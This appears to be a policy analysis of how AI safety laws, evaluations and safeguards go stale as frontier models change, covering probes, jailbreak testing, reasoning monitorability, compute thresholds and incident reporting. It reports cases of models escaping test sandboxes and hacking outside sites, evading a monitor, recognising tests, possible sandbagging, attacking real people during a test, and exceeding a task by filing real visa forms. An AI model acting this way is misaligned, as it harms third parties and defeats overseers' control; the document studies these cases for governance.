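Google DeepMind's experience shows that a new ability can affect screening even when the model's weights do not change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini can accept inputs of about a million tokens, but training probes on such long inputs takes a lot of compute, so the team trained most of them on short ones.

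One common type of probe missed 10% of short attack requests and 88% of attack requests inside very long inputs. After training on long inputs, it missed only 1.3% of the long ones, but the training cost 22 times as much. The team then redesigned the probe. The new design was cheaper to train because it needed only short inputs, and it missed 3% of the long attacks. In the terms of the swap test, engineers could either collect new examples for the old design or redesign the probe so that the old examples were enough.

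Text classifiers also missed some long attacks. When the team asked general language models to judge the same requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks and its smaller relative, Flash Lite, missed 55%. A text classifier can be moved to another model without refitting, but a drafter can't assume it will keep working there, because it also has to handle whatever inputs the new model accepts.

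Wrongful refusals are especially hard to avoid in cybersecurity, where defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking security questions, and the team's chosen probe flagged 7%. When setting the thresholds, the team gave false alarms on everyday traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Another company could reasonably choose a different weighting, and the same company might do so for a more dangerous model.

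### Whether the capacity to rebuild lasts longer

In the year between Anthropic's two papers, the company changed nearly every component of its screening, including the models underneath the classifiers, how the classifiers divided the work and the models they protected. It still used written rules, generated examples from them and paid outsiders to attack the result. This suggests that a developer's ability to rebuild its safeguards can outlast any one safeguard. If so, lawmakers might do better to ask whether a company can renew its safeguards than whether it has a particular one.

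Outside evidence gives the idea some support. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But every system they tested remained vulnerable, and protection varied between companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried a fixed set of attacks on successive chat models for FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison. One developer's newer model had closed a weakness in one domain but was no better in the others, while two other developers' models resisted the attacks across versions.

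Not every frontier developer can rebuild its safeguards for each new model, and those that can may not be able to do so in every field. A company may be able to renew its protection against biological misuse but not against cyberattacks, because each needs its own experts, examples and tests. A developer can also lose this ability if staff leave or budgets shrink, and a rushed release may leave no time to use a good process.

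When protection holds from one model to the next, the developer may have rebuilt its safeguards successfully, or it may have kept a text classifier that still worked. Test scores alone can't distinguish between the two. Better evidence would be how long the company takes to repair a weakness after someone discovers it, measured over several releases. Repeated repairs within days would show that the company can restore protection quickly, which a single good score can't show.

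Rebuilding may become easier. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, to search for better probes. One of its designs, trained only on short inputs, missed 5% of the long attacks. But the team warns that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. A developer that is good at rebuilding can therefore still fall behind such attackers.

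A developer can improve the refusal training of its next open-weight model, but not of the copies of the old one that people have already downloaded. Researchers have tried to make such models harder to modify for harmful use by removing dangerous knowledge from them after training. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples could undo this. Removing harmful topics from the data before pre-training seems to work better, but it has to be done right the first time, so a law covering open-weight models would have to rely on checks before release rather than a promise of later repairs.

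### Visible reasoning

Some protections depend on a property of the model that engineers can't restore by refitting a classifier. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model check this text for signs of harmful intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that the ability to monitor reasoning this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affected it.

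Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the particular model because it works only if the model needs to write down the reasoning that matters, and writes it openly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both conditions to how developers build the model. Better pre-training and some changes in architecture help models solve problems without written reasoning, and later training can give them more control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

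The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring AI systems because several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

A developer that relies on visible reasoning therefore needs to measure again, for each model, how well that reasoning can be monitored, and a good result for the last model is weak evidence about the next. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks successful monitoring into a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each that developers can track. If several indicators show a problem at once, the earliest failed condition is where monitoring first broke down. Even when the exact cause is unclear, the developer learns that it should rely on this safeguard less than before.

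## Capability evaluations and the thresholds that trigger duties

Capability evaluations often determine how much protection a model gets, and laws specify who must run them, usually by setting a threshold. The evaluations become outdated as models change, and most thresholds do too as capable models become cheaper to train.

### How testers build and run an evaluation

Testers start by describing how someone could cause the harm. They pick out the steps that person would find hardest and build tasks to stand in for them, since nobody can safely check a model's help with a pathogen by making the pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biological attack. Novices try to carry out a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure the difference, often called uplift:

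uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed at a task without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to about twice the measured uplift. A larger trial would narrow that range, but the developer would have to pay for another one with the next model.

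Many evaluations involve no human participants. The model gets a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, along with some tools and a limit on time or computation, and software checks whether it succeeded. Developers with safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, so they can compare the result with a preset threshold. That threshold may suit several generations of models, though the tasks often don't.

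### Models reach the top score

A test loses much of its value before any model scores 100%. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Epoch AI's index puts models and tests on one scale with item response theory, a method familiar from exam design. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability rises by two units, its score rises from 50% to 88%. But for a model that starts three units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the score only from 95% to 99%, a gain of fewer than two tasks on a forty-task test.

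Hacking tests other than Cybench have also reached this point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both in May 2026, a month after the model's launch. In ten attempts at each range, it solved one six times and the other, which no model had solved before, three times.

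AI systems have also saturated tests of research ability. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to a text reposted by the Chinese site 53AI, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The same text says that METR, a research organization that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November, reported that the abilities used in AI research were also getting harder to measure.

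Testers can respond with harder tasks, but these take more work to make. If they rate tasks by how long a person needs to complete them, rating a week-long task takes at least a working week of an expert's time. An index such as Epoch's helps a little, because its maintainers can estimate a model's score from any subset of its tests. They can therefore replace a test that has become too easy without restarting the scale, as long as some tests remain that the best models fail.

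### Testers miss what a newer model can do

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Drawing out an ability is called elicitation, and a method that worked on one model can be inadequate for its successor. For example, a compute limit that was more than enough for a model that answered immediately may be too low for one that reasons for hours.

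The number of attempts also matters. If the new Mythos Preview's true success rate on the harder range was 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing, while the chance of ten attempts all failing would have been about 3%.

Refusals can also hide an ability. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits their access, while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that in the weakest sandbox a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and including them would lower the rate to about 16%. The 16% rate describes what the model did when asked, while the 45% rate is closer to what an attacker could expect after overcoming the refusals. A law that requires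 developers to report "the success rate" would let them report either figure.

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioral tests as sufficient evidence that a capability is present, and as often adequate for establishing narrow limits on what a model can do. They object when laws treat such tests as proof that a model has no hidden objectives or no catastrophic ability. Legal drafters can therefore rely on a high score to trigger a duty, but should be more cautious about letting a low score remove one.

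### Models recognize that they are being tested

A third problem arises when the model can tell a test from real use. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance whether it will break rules to finish a task. In one such test before release, AISI found that in 96% of runs Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

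A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. In the worst case, it would behave well whenever it suspected a test and badly otherwise. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, only about four runs in a hundred would show how it behaves in ordinary use. If suspicion had no effect on its behavior, all hundred would. A regulator can't tell from the rate alone which case applies.

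Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators with access to the model's internal activity looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. They found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction. For the earlier Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a rate of about 29% for private suspicion of a test. The 29%, 43% and 96% come from different procedures, so they don't form a trend.

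These figures mostly concern how a model chooses to behave, but the problem also affects measurements of ability. A model that recognizes a dangerous-capability test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might be aware of tests more often, than the company believes.

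Models also mistake real targets for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5, during an AISI hacking test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The team recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Following this advice would make bad results harder to dismiss, but it wouldn't make good results more convincing.

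Looking inside the model may help testers check good results. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes on a model's activations caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside testers seldom have the access needed to run such probes, and engineers must refit a probe for every new model.

### A benchmark that updates itself

One response to aging tests is to automate their replacement. *AIR-BENCH Live*, published in July 2026, rebuilds a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests. The benchmark measures how often models refuse, so it tests a safeguard more than an ability, but the 2024 version aged for the same reasons as Cybench.

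The update begins with software that searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules. A language model extracts clauses that describe a testable harm, and another step either matches each clause to an existing category of risk or proposes a new one for people to review. The first update added 21 categories to the original 314, drawing on 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions. The new categories include theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks.

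For each category, a language model writes eight candidate requests in the voices of invented people. A larger model criticizes them, and the first model rewrites them. The system keeps five, makes a variant of each that appeals to some authority, and translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A judge model scores each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. The evaluation put 2,680 requests to each of 14 models.

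Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.89 and Mistral Large 0.17. On English requests, models scored an average of 0.06 points lower on the new set than on the old one, but the difference varied widely between models. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from fourth place to ninth. Under a law with a pass mark of 0.75, it would have passed on the 2024 requests and failed on the new ones, without any change to the model.

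The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions because filters on the companies' programming interfaces blocked every request before it reached the model. The scores don't show how the models would respond if someone got past the filters, so the refreshed benchmark gave testers the least information about the models that matter most under a frontier law.

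The system also adds a category only after some government has described the harm in writing, so it leaves out dangers that no one has yet regulated. It relies on particular commercial models to write and judge the requests, and its maintainers will have to replace those models when they are retired. A drafter who names a benchmark would also need to fund its upkeep to keep it current.

### Low risk because of limited ability

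An overall finding that a model is safe can become outdated, just as a test score can. In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

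Two reports can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the reason matters to a drafter because it determines how long the verdict can last. A verdict based on the model's inability to do a harmful task holds until a more capable model arrives, whereas one that relies on safeguards to stop a capable model can last longer if the developer keeps those safeguards working.

In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The review came out on November 5, 113 days after the date it describes, which is longer than the average of 71 days between Opus releases in 2025 and 2026.

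The first review was also limited. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more non-public data for the second review.

### Compute thresholds in California and the European Union

A law also has to identify the developers who must do the testing. Compute thresholds have a practical advantage over test scores here, since a developer can estimate a model's training operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is:

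training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 500 billion weights for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but not California's threshold of 10²⁶.

In California, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer. It must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that the strictest rules, including the requirement to publish a safety framework, apply only to developers with $500 million or more in revenue.

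In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Such a challenge relies mainly on evidence that the model lacks an ability, which is the kind of evidence tests are worst at providing.

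The higher threshold dates from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado mainly worries that a threshold meant for a handful of models will cover hundreds.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a compute threshold can also cover too few models. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says this total includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.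 If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law, but the state's duty to publish a report on each frontier model would not apply to most of its releases.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the 10²⁶ FLOP training threshold by itself had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. The company expects the change to bring more of its own models under the rules than models from most competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

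### How fast a fixed number drifts

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. After t years, a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁶ operations would therefore take:

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

This gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. These estimates are uncertain, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

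| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |

At the middle rate, lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ would offset about 15 months of progress. If a legislature amended the law whenever the threshold had drifted tenfold, each threshold would have a shelf life of 15 months. With the revision lags of 8 and 24 months used earlier, the threshold would be stale 34% or 61% of the time, respectively.

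The calculation assumes that a threshold should track a fixed level of ability, which is only one possible purpose. If lawmakers want to cover every model that can do a certain amount of damage, they must keep lowering the number. If they want to cover only the few most advanced models, they may have to raise it as developers train more models with more compute. Maldonado's projections and Kaplan's disclosure seem to require opposite corrections because they concern different aims. If a statute doesn't state the purpose of its threshold, lawmakers who later amend it will have to guess which aim applies.

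Changing a training-compute threshold would not make it count the computing a model does while answering. Compute is still informative, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but a single training run is only a small part of a company's computing.

### Other triggers

Lawmakers could use a measure of the company's size, or of the model's ability, in place of training compute or alongside it.

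| Trigger | What makes it stale | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More efficient training; longer reasoning after training | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Cost of training | The same gains, plus cheaper chips | The same models |
| Company revenue | Inflation and growth of the industry, both slow | Well-funded developers with few customers |
| Research spending | Inflation, and AI that makes research cheaper | Small teams that build on others' models |
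| Measured ability | Saturated tests, weak elicitation, awareness of tests | Abilities that testers don't look for or can't draw out |

Revenue is the easiest of these to check, since companies already keep audited accounts. A new model doesn't change the measure, and an amount such as $500 million will probably mean much the same in three years. But revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A developer could raise billions, train a frontier model for internal use and stay below the threshold because it sells nothing, while a large retailer with a modest chatbot would far exceed it. California excludes the retailer by applying its strictest rules only to developers that meet both the compute threshold and the revenue test, but the developer with no sales would still escape those rules.

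A threshold based on research spending would cover a developer with no customers. It would also apply before any particular model exists, so it suits duties on the company better than duties on each model. But the law would have to define which salaries, chips and cloud contracts count as AI research, and a company could move some of them to an affiliate. The threshold may also become less reliable as AI takes over research, because a given budget will buy more progress if the work gets cheaper. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

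A threshold based on the cost of a training run becomes outdated over time, as a compute threshold does. New York's law at first included a $100 million floor on compute cost. It also covered distilled models, which developers train on a stronger model's outputs, in order to reach models that are capable despite little training compute. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions in favor of California's language, according to Maldonado.

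A threshold based on measured ability comes closest to what lawmakers care about. Maldonado proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. But someone would have to test a model to learn whether the duty to test applies to it. A developer would also benefit from a low score, so it would have little reason to draw out the model's full capabilities during testing.

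Pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before post-training, avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Post-training could therefore make models much more dangerous without bringing them any closer to a threshold based on loss.

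Using two triggers in sequence avoids needing test results to decide who must test. A measure that is easy to obtain and hard to dispute, such as compute or spending, can decide who must test, and the results can decide what else the developer must do. The first threshold can then be set low, since a harmless developer caught by mistake would only have to undergo an evaluation. The threshold will still become outdated, so someone needs the legal power to change it.

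### The duty to test and the choice of test

A duty to test before release can outlast any particular test, as the invented clause about Intrusion Test 1.0 showed, and a law can set standards for a good test without naming one. It could require the test to include tasks that the strongest models still fail. It could require developers to disclose the tools, number of attempts and computation they allowed, and to count refusals separately from failures. It could also require them to report how often the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested, and what they did to find out whether that changed its behavior. These requirements would suit a hacking test as well as a biological one, but someone would have to judge whether a developer had made a serious effort to meet them.

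The requirement to test "before release" may become outdated sooner than the rest of the duty. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. A company could use a new model for months on its own research without testing it, and still meet a pre-release duty by testing it just before sale. Problems can also appear after the test. The Institute for Security and Technology considers evaluation before deployment necessary, but wants the emphasis to move toward staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. Drafters could tie the duty to the first substantial use of a model, inside or outside the company, and require another test when the model's abilities or tools change.

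## Incident reporting, organizational security and governance review

Incident reporting, organizational security and governance review apply to the company, so their general duties mostly still apply when the model changes. Their details depend more on the model. California's definition of a reportable incident failed within seven months of taking effect, security settings chosen for one model may not suit the next, and a release review relies on test results that apply only to the model under review.

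### What California requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

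Any of four events counts as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

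The second event has a very high threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

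The duty to report, the two deadlines and the named state office would not have to change if a developer replaced its model. The 24-hour rule is especially durable because the authority to be notified depends on the circumstances. The definition of a reportable incident is more likely to become outdated, since it depends on what legislators in 2025 expected a serious failure to look like.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not count

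In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the event. California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

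The statute's wording supports the officials. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the attack caused no death, injury or serious harm to property, and this rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth comes closest, because the models got past a barrier their developer had set up. But that clause requires deception, and a model can leave a test environment without deceiving anyone. It also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that preferred not to report could dispute that either requirement was met.

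SB 53's reporting duty also covers only incidents involving frontier models, and the law merely encourages reports about other models. A developer would not have to report an incident involving a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, however the law defined "incident."

There have been other cases like the one at Hugging Face. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the governor's office, mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30, 2026, that no such escape had clearly met the definition.

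The state had other legal tools, and in November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, saying that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The attorney general brought the suit more than three months after the intrusion, and could do so partly because OpenAI had chosen to disclose it.

### A definition that was narrow from the start

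Legislators deliberately created part of the gap in California's definition that new models later exposed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. One limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm, so earlier drafts must have covered some near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't.

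It is unclear whether those drafts would have covered Hugging Face, but the history matters when planning a remedy. A scheduled review can catch outdated wording, but legislators who narrowed a clause on purpose may refuse to widen it even after repeated reviews.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". The legislature apparently expected the definition of a model to become outdated but not that of an incident, as the usual sorting would suggest.

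A rough calculation shows how long an inadequate definition could stay in force. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, became law that September and took effect the following January. A correction introduced in January 2027 and following the same calendar would take effect in January 2028. By then the original definition would have been in force for 24 months and visibly inadequate for 17 of them, or 71% of the time. The earlier estimate for the hacking test Cybench was only 55%, even with a 24-month revision lag. An urgent bill could shorten the delay, but it is plainly unsafe to write the definition of an incident into statute and not revisit it.

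Similar laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, use essentially California's definition, according to Fischer and Presta. That definition failed after the legislatures had adopted it, about five months before the laws take effect.

Reportable incidents have been hard to define even outside AI. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years later the country still had no settled definition of which incidents count. For AI, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. California enacted its own definition two months later.

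### What wider definitions would catch

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law. According to Constantin, it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Its proposed definition of such incidents covers conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

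On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, directing a state agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider, among other things, a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covers the recent cases. In November, the agency recommended wider incident reporting.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on the day of the order, proposes that reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* offers a simple definition that includes near misses: an incident is an event that caused, or could have caused, real-world harm.

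The next table applies three definitions to three real events. GovAI's brief mentions the attempt to insert malicious code. The visa case comes from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Apart from the officials' view of the Hugging Face case, the table's answers are interpretations of the definitions' wording, not rulings.

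| Event | California's current definition | OpenAI's proposal | Harm or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models enter Hugging Face's systems | No, according to state officials | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent tries to insert malicious code into an open-source project | Probably not | Depends on what the code could do | Yes |
| A model files visa applications on a live government site | No | Probably not, since it bypassed no security controls | Arguably |

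OpenAI's wording fits the incident that prompted it, but it would not cover a model that causes trouble using access nobody had blocked. The definition based on effects should last longer because it doesn't specify how the model misbehaves.

Its disadvantage is that "could have caused harm" has no obvious limit. Testers deliberately put models in situations where they might misbehave, and every escape from a weak test environment might count as a near miss. The Office of Emergency Services could receive thousands of reports about tests that worked as planned. SB 53's exception for deliberate tests of deception suggests a solution, which is to exclude what happens inside a test until the model affects a real person or an outside system. This boundary would apply equally to chatbots, coding agents and future kinds of AI system.

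Someone would still have to sort the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

The European Union has a similar difficulty. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, although Fischer and Presta note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

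### Deadlines and recipients

The November recommendations would also shorten California's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. None of these deadlines refers to a model, but AI agents can do damage quickly, so a deadline that once seemed short enough may later seem too long. Under the swap test, deadlines therefore count as needing occasional retuning.

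A shorter deadline helps less than it seems to, because the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident:

total delay = time to discover + time to report

The governor's order refers to AI agents that hacked other companies "undetected for months". If discovery takes 90 days, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 2 reduces the longest lawful delay between an incident and its report from 105 days to 92, about 12%. Better monitoring could shorten this delay much more, but it has to keep up with what models can do.

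Who should receive an incident report depends only indirectly on the model. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. A report to California's emergency office would not have warned Australia. As agents reach more systems in more countries, a duty to notify those affected, in addition to the state, becomes more useful.

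Political decisions can also change who receives incident reports. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a new White House task force chose a defense official to design a process for AI companies to report incidents to the federal government. A legislature can prepare for such changes without knowing anything about future models.

### Security levels and lasting controls

Organizational security includes limits on who can reach the weights, checks on staff, logs of what people and programs do, and plans for responding to a breach. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, groups such protection into five levels based on the strongest type of attacker each is likely to stop.

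| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
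| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the model weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and running programs to detect disloyal insiders. The arrival of a new model is no reason to repeal a duty to take these precautions, because they were sensible ways to protect valuable secrets long before frontier models existed.

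The incidents of 2026 provide some support for relying on established controls. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures at frontier companies came from faulty testing environments, not from models outsmarting the people in charge of them, and that cybersecurity standards already several years old could have prevented the faults. This suggests that neglecting established standards can be enough to cause a serious incident. The argument concerns containment during tests, so it provides little evidence about whether the same standards would stop a well-funded thief.

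Lawmakers and companies have since moved toward stating security goals and leaving the exact measures open. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI used RAND's third security level as a minimum. The final code, published in July 2025, instead has developers state which attackers they intend to stop, given their models' current and expected capabilities. When Anthropic announced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, and a statute listing them all would have needed constant revision.

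### What a new model changes for security

A more capable model is more attractive to a thief. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, so anyone who stole its weights could run it without the screening that Anthropic applies to Fable. If the next generation is better at finding software flaws, the same security measures will be protecting a more dangerous model.

The commercial value of old weights, by contrast, falls quickly. At the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency estimated earlier, a model that cost $600 million to train could be matched for about $100 million a year later, ignoring changes in chip prices, so a thief would save much less by stealing it. But a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after it becomes cheaper to match, so a company can't relax its protection in proportion to the price.

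Some security settings depend on the model in ways that are easy to miss. One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit works because weights are large and take time to copy:

time to copy = size of the weights / permitted speed

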